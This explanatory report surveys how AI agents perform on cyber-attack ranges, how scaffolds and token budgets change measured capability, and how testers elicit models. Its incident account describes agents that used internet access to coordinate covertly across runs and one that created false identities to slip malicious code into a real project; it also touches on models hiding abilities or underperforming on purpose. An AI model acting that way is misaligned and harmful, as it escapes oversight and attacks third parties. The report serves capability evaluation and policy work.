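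The flaw dates from 2017 and is well documented, so Sonnet 4.5 had probably learned about it in training. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar flaw. It also succeeded in only two of five trials, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. On five of the nine ranges in Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 could not make meaningful progress without the toolkit.

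The difference between 48 databases and "at least two" may also matter. In the commands Anthropic published, Sonnet 4.5 sent each later instruction through the original exploit, which the Incalmo researchers had found unreliable in earlier agents. Incalmo avoids this and can repeat the same steps for every database. Sonnet 4.5 may have stopped needing the toolkit's library of exploits sooner than its tools for repetitive work.

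Anthropic's comparison does not include Sonnet 4.5 with the Incalmo toolkit on this network, so we can't tell whether Incalmo still improves the model's results even though the model can succeed without it. If Sonnet 4.5 had succeeded in all five trials with Incalmo, its success rate would have been more than double its rate without the toolkit.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has tested stronger models on its own ranges, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines divided into four separate parts. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with the same limit and was the first model to finish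 the attack, which it did in three of 10 attempts.

Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model and reported that it finished The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in three of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of 10 attempts, making it the second model to solve an AISI range.

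Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap as large as three successes against six would still appear about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which is further evidence of improvement. AISI attributes the change to the new checkpoint and notes that a developer can make a model noticeably more capable without releasing it under a new name.

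AISI's reports on Mythos Preview mention no attack toolkit like Incalmo, and the scaffold AISI uses for its short hacking tasks is deliberately simple. The results suggest that a strong model can complete a long attack on a weakly defended network without a ready-made function for each stage. A toolkit might still have helped, since the first version of Mythos Preview failed in seven of 10 attempts.

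### Zero Energy

In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the builders arranged weaknesses into a route for the agent to find. AISI built Zero Energy to test whether a model could discover and exploit a route that nobody had deliberately created. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders followed many standard defensive practices, including threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an intruder might attack.

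AISI published the results in December 2026 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared the five hours spent passing the test with the five months spent building it. That comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would need.

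GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. It might not always succeed, but if its true success rate there were below 78%, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be less than 5%. It was far more consistent than Mythos Preview had been seven months earlier on The Last Ones, which AISI considers significantly easier, though it can't say by how much.

Both Astra models formed ideas about where the network might be weak, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its ranges before. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models, one level above OpenAI's rating for Sol.

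Several conditions of the test limit what the result means for real networks:

- AISI switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The result describes what the models can do, not what an ordinary user can get them to do.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. The test could not show whether the models would avoid detection or keep their access on a monitored network.
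- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began with a foothold inside the network.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in but also less to search through.
- The models had no internet access, so they could not download extra tools or look up flaws during a run.

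The foothold makes Zero Energy a better test of moving through a network than of getting into one. AISI plans to test these skills separately in the next version by starting some runs outside the network and others inside it.

Active defenders could also change the result considerably. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on networks without defenders, but only 0% to 55% of the time when AI agents defended the networks. On one simulated military network, an Opus 4.6 defender fully contained the attack in 48 minutes, before the attacker compromised any of the 15 machines. The strongest attacker was also Opus 4.6, which is older than either Astra model, so these figures are not a prediction of how Astra would perform against the same defence.

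Thesis9's account describes the test conditions in detail but does not name the scaffold. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show whether Astra can break into a hardened network from a bare command-line loop or needed a more elaborate scaffold. OpenAI ran Astra in Codex with up to 64 subagents for some of its own tests, but AISI may have used a different setup.

A library of exploits like Incalmo's is less likely to explain the result, because the network had no planted route and nobody could have stocked the library with the right exploits in advance. The models also reportedly built some of their tools themselves. General support, such as good notes or helper agents, could still have contributed a great deal.

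Sol's failure is also hard to interpret because, as AISI acknowledges, Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Under the conditions of this test, the gap between the models was large (no successes versus 12 out of 12), but a better scaffold might have narrowed it.

### GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests

Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra were more mixed. Astra averaged 59% on the 10 multi-stage scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol, and succeeded at least once on nine of them. If each scenario counts equally, Astra averaged about 66% on those nine, so it often failed at operations it was able to complete. It also solved one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

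Irregular also gave both models 226 challenges on current software and devices, without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are predictions, and they seem rough, since both models did at least slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. But the results show that Astra's new skill includes finding flaws in real products. It found a previously unknown weakness in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server. It also found one in a browser, although Irregular had turned off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to defeat.

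Irregular concludes that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's result is consistent with this, because a well-designed company network can still contain a mistake in how its parts fit together, while Irregular's hardest challenges require breaking a single well-protected product. Astra was also barely stealthier than Sol, succeeding on 52% of attempts at evasion tasks compared with 51%, so the absence of defenders on Zero Energy matters more.

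Irregular describes its tasks but not the scaffold around the models, so its figures cannot show whether Astra needed less support than Sol. A few months earlier, tests by the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab had found the kind of weaknesses that scaffolds are meant to address. Its *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading systems could get through parts of realistic company networks, but they missed hidden entry points, struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in, and varied a lot between runs. Astra's consistency on Zero Energy suggests progress on these problems, though the two tests used different networks and models.

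### Open-weight models

The models that did best on these ranges are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and control access. An attacker who wants a model without those controls has to use one with downloadable weights, which will usually be weaker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in tests of models released between January and September 2025.

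AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding earlier closed models with similar results. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months, while V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later found that another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed American models on hacking.

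The larger lag on the range could mean that open models most need help with long attacks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that one can't tell from this record whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or couldn't keep planning and working over a task this long. AISI also considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are only a few of them.

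The two explanations call for different scaffolds. If GLM-5.2 lost track of its plan, a task tree or lasting memory might get it past the eleventh step. If it couldn't carry out the step, it would need a tool that could do it, such as an exploit library. AISI tried neither remedy. It made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks its tests probably underestimate them slightly.

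Earlier experiments give mixed evidence. Small models with Incalmo beat large models without it, but Incalmo already contained the exploits needed for the networks in that experiment. Weak models gained little or nothing when a scaffold left the technical work to them, as Google's debugging tools and the team of web specialists did.

A toolkit can therefore close the gap on a network whose flaws its builders anticipated. On a network like Zero Energy, it would have to enable the model to find new weaknesses, which none of these scaffolds has done for a model that couldn't already. GLM-5.2 is far more capable than the open models in the older experiments, so it may benefit more from memory and planning than they did. Nobody appears to have tested a current open model on The Last Ones with and without those features.

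Low prices give open models another advantage. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy 71 runs with V4-Pro. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed 97% of the time. But if V4-Pro could never complete a necessary step, all 71 would fail.

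Attackers are already combining open models with ready-made scaffolds. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC warned in November of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency linked the rise to hacking frameworks that security professionals had developed for authorised testing. Attackers run these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

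According to the NCSC, these frameworks search exhaustively, work faster than people and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, gave attackers no tools beyond those a typical attacker could already get, and were noisy enough to detect easily. So far, combining the frameworks with models has made familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent. The NCSC's account does not separate the frameworks' contribution from the models', and it contains nothing comparable to what Astra did on Zero Energy.

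OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match it between about March and June 2027. This is a simple extrapolation, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps of closed ones. A good scaffold could bring the date forward for some kinds of attack. Developers of closed models can use better scaffolds too, so the lag might not shrink. But a company with an unpatched flaw needs to know when a freely available system will be able to exploit it, even if closed models are still ahead.

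### No special toolkit, but still a scaffold

Stronger models may be able to attack a network without a scaffold designed for hacking, such as Incalmo's five ready-made tasks, but they still need software to run their commands. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without a hacking scaffold on the Equifax network in two of five trials. It did have Kali Linux, whose security tools took people years to develop.

Long runs require memory management as well as a way to execute commands. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, which probably produced much more text than a model can read at once. Even a scaffold with no knowledge of hacking has to summarise or discard old text in a run that long, or give the model a way to do so.

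In *Freehand*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and several universities, argue that strong models should make most of these decisions themselves. Their scaffold gives the model a command line, control over its own memory, and a meter. Its instructions are about 200 words long and don't prescribe a way of working. The model decides how long to let a command run and which parts of its working text to keep. Common scaffolds fix these choices before the model sees the task, which the researchers argue helps weaker models but holds back the strongest ones.

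Freehand outperformed more prescriptive scaffolds across five kinds of task and three families of leading models, and was faster and cheaper. The tasks were general agent work rather than intrusions, so the finding may not apply to a network where a wrong action can lock the agent out. However, it is consistent with Incalmo's failure on the university network, which Lin and colleagues blamed on Incalmo's rigid sequence of tasks.

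A company's small test shows how one fixed rule can hinder a model. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran two Claude models through eight short jobs, twice each, in both a prescriptive scaffold and a minimal one, for 64 runs in total. The minimal scaffold passed all 32 of its runs, and the prescriptive one passed 29. All three failures were on a job that took 35 seconds, and the prescriptive scaffold stopped every command after 20. On the other jobs, the minimal scaffold was 13% to 17% cheaper. The smaller model also did better in the minimal scaffold, contrary to the pattern that Zeng and colleagues describe. The test is too small to settle this disagreement, and one of its eight jobs was designed to expose the time limit.

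Freehand is still a scaffold, because it stores the model's notes, runs its commands and shows it how much it has spent. If stronger models do best in software like this, a plain standard set-up could become a fairer test of them than it was of older models. The set-up would still have to be well made, because a poorly chosen time limit or a short memory can make a capable model fail.

### What training can replace

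Training seems to have taken over some of the jobs that scaffolds used to do, but others have to stay outside the model.

| What the scaffold supplied | Can training replace it? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of flaws and how to exploit them | Largely, for well-known flaws. Astra also found new ones. |
| Correct commands and custom tools | Increasingly. Both Astra models built or repaired tools on Zero Energy. |
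| A plan, and recovery from failed steps | In part. Astra still failed about two in five attempts at Irregular's scenarios. |
| Notes that outlast the model's working text | Training can teach a model to keep notes, but software has to store them. |
| Network access, parallel helpers and running time | No. Whoever runs the agent has to provide them. |

The evidence that stronger models can do without special scaffolds is strongest for knowledge of flaws, because in Anthropic's comparison Sonnet 4.5 did by itself what Incalmo had done for Sonnet 3.5. The evidence is more indirect for planning, because AISI and Irregular compared different models, and a test with a fixed scaffold shows only that the newer model did better in it. To find out whether newer models have learned to plan without a separate planning layer, researchers would have to run an old and a new model, each with and without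 that layer, and check whether it helps the new model less.

Even a model that has learned to plan and keep notes depends on what its operator lets it use, and one setting, such as internet access, can matter a lot. During testing in July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total, and gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent used that access to leave public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them.

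No scaffold connected these agents, but internet access let them improvise a shared memory across separate runs. It also let an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 create false identities and try to get malicious code into a real software project, where a human maintainer stopped it. AISI has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access, and that access was off on Zero Energy. A stronger model may need fewer instructions on how to use a tool, so each additional tool may add more to what the agent can do.

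Larger token budgets may also help explain why toolkits have become less necessary. Sonnet 4 used fewer than 300,000 tokens in an average successful attack with Incalmo. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million on The Last Ones, more than 300 times as many. The networks were different, so the ratio doesn't measure how many tokens a toolkit saves. But a model with such a large budget can look for a working approach by trial and error, so it has less need for a toolkit that supplies one somebody has already tested.

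## How the token budget changes measured capability

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Researchers usually measure it in tokens, counting both those the model reads and those it writes. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes how AI developers, after GPT-4, began to use more compute each time a model runs instead of relying on ever larger training runs. Anyone who runs an agent can do something similar by letting it use more tokens. With the same model and scaffold, the agent may then finish an attack that a lower limit would have cut short.

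### One long attempt or many short ones

An operator can spend 50 million tokens on one attempt or on ten attempts of 5 million each. A long attempt gives the agent more chance to recover from a bad choice. If it spends 4 million tokens on a server that leads nowhere, it has 46 million left to try every other server it has found, compared with 1 million in a short attempt. Ten short attempts give the agent ten fresh starts, so it may avoid the bad choice in one of them. But it has to rediscover in each attempt what it learned in the others, and it can't finish a job that takes more than 5 million tokens. UK AISI reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

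McFadyen and colleagues measured this trade-off on tasks other than hacking. They compared one run that used a whole budget with ten runs that shared it, and counted a success if any of the ten solved the task. With a total of 10 million tokens, the ten short runs solved 72% of tasks on TerminalBench, a set of command-line jobs, and the single run solved 66%. With less than about 5 million tokens in total, splitting the budget did not help, because each run was too short to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long one.

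*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Independent attempts provide a baseline, since an operator who makes ten times as many as another has ten-to-one odds of producing the best one. At first, extending a run improved the solution by more than this baseline. Beyond a certain budget, the gains slowed and starting again became the better use of extra tokens.

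Making many attempts works only if the operator can tell which one succeeded. In hacking this is usually easy, because the operator can check whether the agent has the stolen data.

### Working past the memory limit

A long attempt soon produces more text than a model can process at once. Context compaction lets the agent continue by replacing older text with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models.

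The model rereads its working text at every turn, and the budget counts that text each time. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the text is 100,000 tokens long after 50 turns, and the agent has used about 2.5 million tokens in total. After 100 turns, the text reaches the model's context limit of 200,000 tokens, and the total is about 10 million. To use a much larger budget in the same run, the agent needs a way to shorten its text.

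Without some way to shorten the text, the run ends there, even if the operator has set a budget of 50 million tokens. With compaction and 10,000-token summaries, that budget would allow roughly 700 turns and about a dozen summaries. These estimates use an invented turn length, and real turns vary widely, but at this rate a run under AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens would end before the first summary.

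### What larger budgets revealed

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests that AISI and Irregular ran on models released in or before November 2025. Each organisation used part of its own private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or something similar. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

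In AISI's results, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which works out to roughly 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, gaining 5.4 points takes another 2 million tokens when the budget is 2 million and another 50 million when it is 50 million. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely, because success cannot exceed 100%.

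A likely reason for the steady rise is that longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, UK AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens, across all agents. Tasks that would take a skilled person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, although individual tasks varied a lot. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and each increase lets agents finish a few more.

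The token budget also changes estimates of how long a task a model can complete. The table includes a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Tokens per task | Required success rate | Length of task for a human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, current frontier | 2.5 million | 80% | About 2 hours |
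| AISI, current frontier | 50 million | 80% | About 14 hours |
| AISI, one recent model | 2.5 million | 80% | About 40 minutes |
| AISI, the same model | 50 million | 80% | About 4 hours |
| Lyptus, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million | 50% | About 3 hours |

The Lyptus figure of 3 hours and AISI's figure of 2 hours are for similar budgets but aren't directly comparable, because the Lyptus figure requires success only half the time and comes from different tasks.

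For frontier models, a token budget twenty times larger made the estimated task length about seven times longer. If only a shortage of tokens limited the agents, the increase should have been at least twentyfold. They must therefore also fail long tasks for other reasons, such as a missing skill or a mistake they never notice. The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the 2-hour one because it comes from extending a fitted curve past the longest task in AISI's set, which AISI says takes an expert 12 hours.

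McFadyen and colleagues analysed how the curves differ between models. In their main experiment, they ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge. Every model used the same ReAct scaffold and had five runs per task in each condition. For hacking, they reused AISI's results from a similar set-up on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones.

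On the capture-the-flag tasks, the curves became steeper with almost every new model, and all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. The newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, with the largest gains in both on the hardest tasks. They also needed fewer tokens when they succeeded. However, UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

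A model's progress can level off for different reasons as its token budget grows. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still making progress near the 100-million-token limit. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of it.

Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. For example, an agent can see whether an exploit opened the server, which helps it decide whether to try something else. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and 9 without it. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million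 added only 0.3 points.

Defensive security work may benefit less than attack from larger token budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that higher budgets improved results on Cybench, though unevenly. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best score at a comparatively low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily do better. Two benchmarks are too few to settle whether larger budgets favour attackers, particularly since the tasks differ in ways besides attack versus defence.

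### The joint exercise of 2025

In an international testing exercise that UK AISI helped run in 2025, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes on Cybench and InterCode. One of the two open models tended to stop early, leaving much of its budget unused. The other reached the limit more often but did not use the additional tokens productively. The organisers warned that more capable models might behave differently and advised evaluators to set the limit beyond the point where the success rate stops rising.

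The results differ from those of 2026 partly because the exercise tested a single doubling, while going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is more than four doublings. In AISI's example, one doubling would add only about 5 percentage points, which a small study could miss. But the run records also suggest that these models could not make good use of more time, whatever the limit.

Even some stronger agents stop before they have to. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr gives the example of PostTrainBench, which allows an agent ten hours to improve a language model. Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. A scaffold that asks the agent to continue could therefore raise its score under the same time limit. Evaluators need to report how many tokens an agent used as well as how many it was allowed.

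### Cost per success

A low success rate may be good enough for an attacker if attempts are cheap, while very expensive attempts may make even a high rate of little use. Irregular proposed combining success rate and cost in a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, the cost per success is $10 ÷ 0.30, or about $33.

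The result depends on when the operator stops a failing attempt. Successful attempts end early, so the average cost is often less than the full budget. The next table uses invented success rates and a price of $1 per million tokens.

| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $2 | 1% | $200 |
| 5 million | $5 | 5% | $100 |
| 10 million | $9 | 20% | $45 |
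| 20 million | $17 | 35% | $49 |
| 50 million | $35 | 45% | $78 |
| 100 million | $62 | 47% | $132 |

On difficult tasks, AISI and Irregular found that raising the token limit first lowers the cost per success and then increases it. At a limit of 2 million tokens, the operator pays for many attempts that end before they can succeed. A higher limit lets more of them finish. Once most of the attempts that could succeed have done so, the operator is paying to continue attempts in which the model has made a fatal error, followed a useless lead or met a problem it cannot solve.

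AISI suggests that evaluators can avoid overspending by using the lowest point of the curve. That point is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but it would be a poor place to stop a hazard test. In the table, the model succeeds 20% of the time at the cheapest limit, 10 million tokens, and 47% of the time at 100 million. A criminal with thousands of possible victims may care most about the cheapest success, but an intelligence service that wants access to one particular network may be willing to pay three times as much for a better chance.

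Cost per success also hides differences between tasks. In a review of ways to measure agents, METR notes that dividing the cost of an attempt by its success rate gives the expected cost of a success when retries are independent. But if the 20% success rate in the table meant that the model always solved one task in five and never solved the other four, retrying a failed task would only waste money.

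Attempts in real tests are fairly inexpensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's cost from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. AISI reports that every run GPT-6.2 Astra completed on Zero Energy succeeded, so failed attempts added nothing to the cost of a success.

AI bills can grow without AI becoming less economical, because larger tasks would also cost more if people did them. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on the same task. The 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. If a model at that price succeeded once in ten runs, a success would cost $850, less than half the expert's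 fee.

Raising the token budget also takes less skill than improving the scaffold. On the two ranges that UK AISI used for an earlier study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular technical expertise. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan (2026) expects the number of tokens a group can process to limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs. In Heelan's experiments, agents built more than 40 exploits across six scenarios, and GPT-5.2 solved every scenario. These results are good evidence for the forecast as it applies to writing exploits, which an agent can test repeatedly in private. But the forecast also covers breaking into networks and staying there, where an attacker with a larger budget cannot always try again after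 a defender has noticed the first attempt.

### Which budget a threshold should name

Suppose a law covers any model that succeeds at least 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert four hours. By AISI's estimates, one recent model would be far below that threshold with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and right at it with 50 million, using the same scaffold. If the law does not specify a token budget, whoever sets the budget for the test can therefore determine whether the model is covered.

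Published benchmark results often omit the limits on tokens and turns. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported benchmark results, including research papers, developers' safety reports and public leaderboards. Of these, 42 did not report a token limit and 57 did not report a turn limit. A regulator could not tell from most of these sources whether a model scored low because it was weak or because it ran out of tokens or turns.

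A token limit is easy to apply, but the cost of using that many tokens changes as prices fall. Fifty million tokens might be a serious expense for a novice one year and a trivial one the next. A dollar limit follows an attacker's means more closely, but a price cut could then suddenly push an unchanged model over the threshold. Either limit would need regular revision.

Another option is to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. METR considers a single score adequate when extra spending barely changes it, and UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks. But on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had reached that point at 50 million tokens. Finding that point can also be expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens,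 and introduces a tool that ends testing early where estimates are already precise or stable enough.

A rule could instead use two points on the curve. McFadyen and colleagues note that low-budget results show what people with few resources could do, while high-budget results show what well-funded groups could achieve. A model that can complete an attack for $10 might then need safeguards against casual misuse, while one that needs $10,000 might raise concerns mainly about states and organised criminals. Lawmakers would have to decide which attackers each safeguard should stop.

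The curve also depends on how evaluators measure it. McFadyen and colleagues ran agents with a large budget and recorded when each success occurred, which let them calculate results for every smaller budget. METR points out that an agent may work differently if it knows its limit in advance. An agent that expected only 2.5 million tokens might skip slow searches and do better at that budget than the long runs suggest. A rule would need to specify whether the agent knows its limit.

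Even when the token budget is stated, the result still depends on the scaffold. AISI cautions that it cannot precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model to the gains from larger budgets. Newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. But they could use it only because the scaffold kept shortening their working text, a process called compaction. The two contributions are becoming harder to separate as developers prepare models for such scaffolds. OpenAI, for example, lists better long-running work "through context compaction" among the improvements in GPT-5.2-Codex. In the earlier arithmetic example, an agent without compaction would stop after about 10 million tokens, so a legal limit of 50 million would mean little unless the rule also specified how the scaffold must handle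 the agent's memory.

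## Whether testers can find the best scaffold before release

Although a rule can fix a token budget in advance, nobody can list the scaffolds that people will write after a model's release. To judge a model by the best scaffolded system, testers have to build a good scaffold themselves and then estimate how much better someone else's might be. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best. The "elicitation gap" is the difference between a test result and what other people can get out of the same model.

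### How testers elicit a model

METR's 2024 guidelines divide the tasks into two sets. Testers improve the model's training, instructions and scaffold on a development set, where they can study every failure. They then run the finished agent on a separate test set. Only the test-set score counts, because an agent tuned to particular tasks tends to do better on them than on new ones.

Much of the work consists of reading records of failed runs and deciding what went wrong. METR distinguishes three kinds of failure:

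| Kind of failure | Examples | What testers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works for every kind of task | The scaffold cuts off the instructions. The model refuses, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. | Fix it even during the final test, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea or forgets the goal. | Try to fix it on the development set, then let any remaining failures count |
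| Trade-off: a fix helps some tasks and harms others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development set and let the rest count |

Under these rules, Claude Code's refusal to attack the university network in the study by Lin and colleagues would be a spurious failure and would not be evidence of what the model can do. Forgetting is harder to classify, because METR lists trouble using earlier information as a real failure, but task trees and separate memory stores have since fixed some of it. METR acknowledges that a "real" failure may come from an unsophisticated scaffold, where better tools would take a lot of work to design. Incalmo was one such tool. A failure labeled "real" is therefore one that the testers found no way to fix, though another team may still find one.

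Testers can stop working on the development set once they have fixed all the spurious failures and either every other major type of failure or the five most important types. METR then asks for checks on the result. A development score far above the test score suggests that the scaffold fits the development tasks too closely. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Testers can also try the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure does not uncover the ability, it might also miss one that a developer or a model had concealed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

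At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that their safety margin, an allowance for later improvements, is large enough. METR suggests checking both claims afterwards by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the model's later performance with the forecast.

UK AISI's 2025 protocol covers similar ground as a checklist for its own researchers. They choose a baseline and a type of analysis before an experiment, run a pilot, and keep test answers from leaking into development. They also fix egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They report failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. If so, a scaffold tuned for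 an older model may be a poor starting point for a new one.

Transcripts help testers judge whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks. A pass rate alone does not show this, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out. Two models could both score 30%, one because it failed at the hacking and the other because it kept hitting the same time limit.

This takes time testers may not have. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* estimates that an experienced small team could carry out its procedure within a month, but calls it labour-intensive. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, standard tests with elicitation tailored to the model that take one to two weeks, and the deepest assessments, which take several weeks. AISI wrote then that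 it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit as much capability as a well-motivated attacker could.

### How large the gap has been

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the gap. It compared very different improvements on one scale by estimating how much more training compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with a new tool as a plain model trained with compute C′, the tool's "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. Toolformer, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20.

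Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But the data came from other people's papers, and Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark also does not mean the model improved at everything, as it tends to with extra training. Some enhancements also needed much more compute to run. One agent design improved performance on programming tasks more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have, but used about 80 times as much compute per answer.

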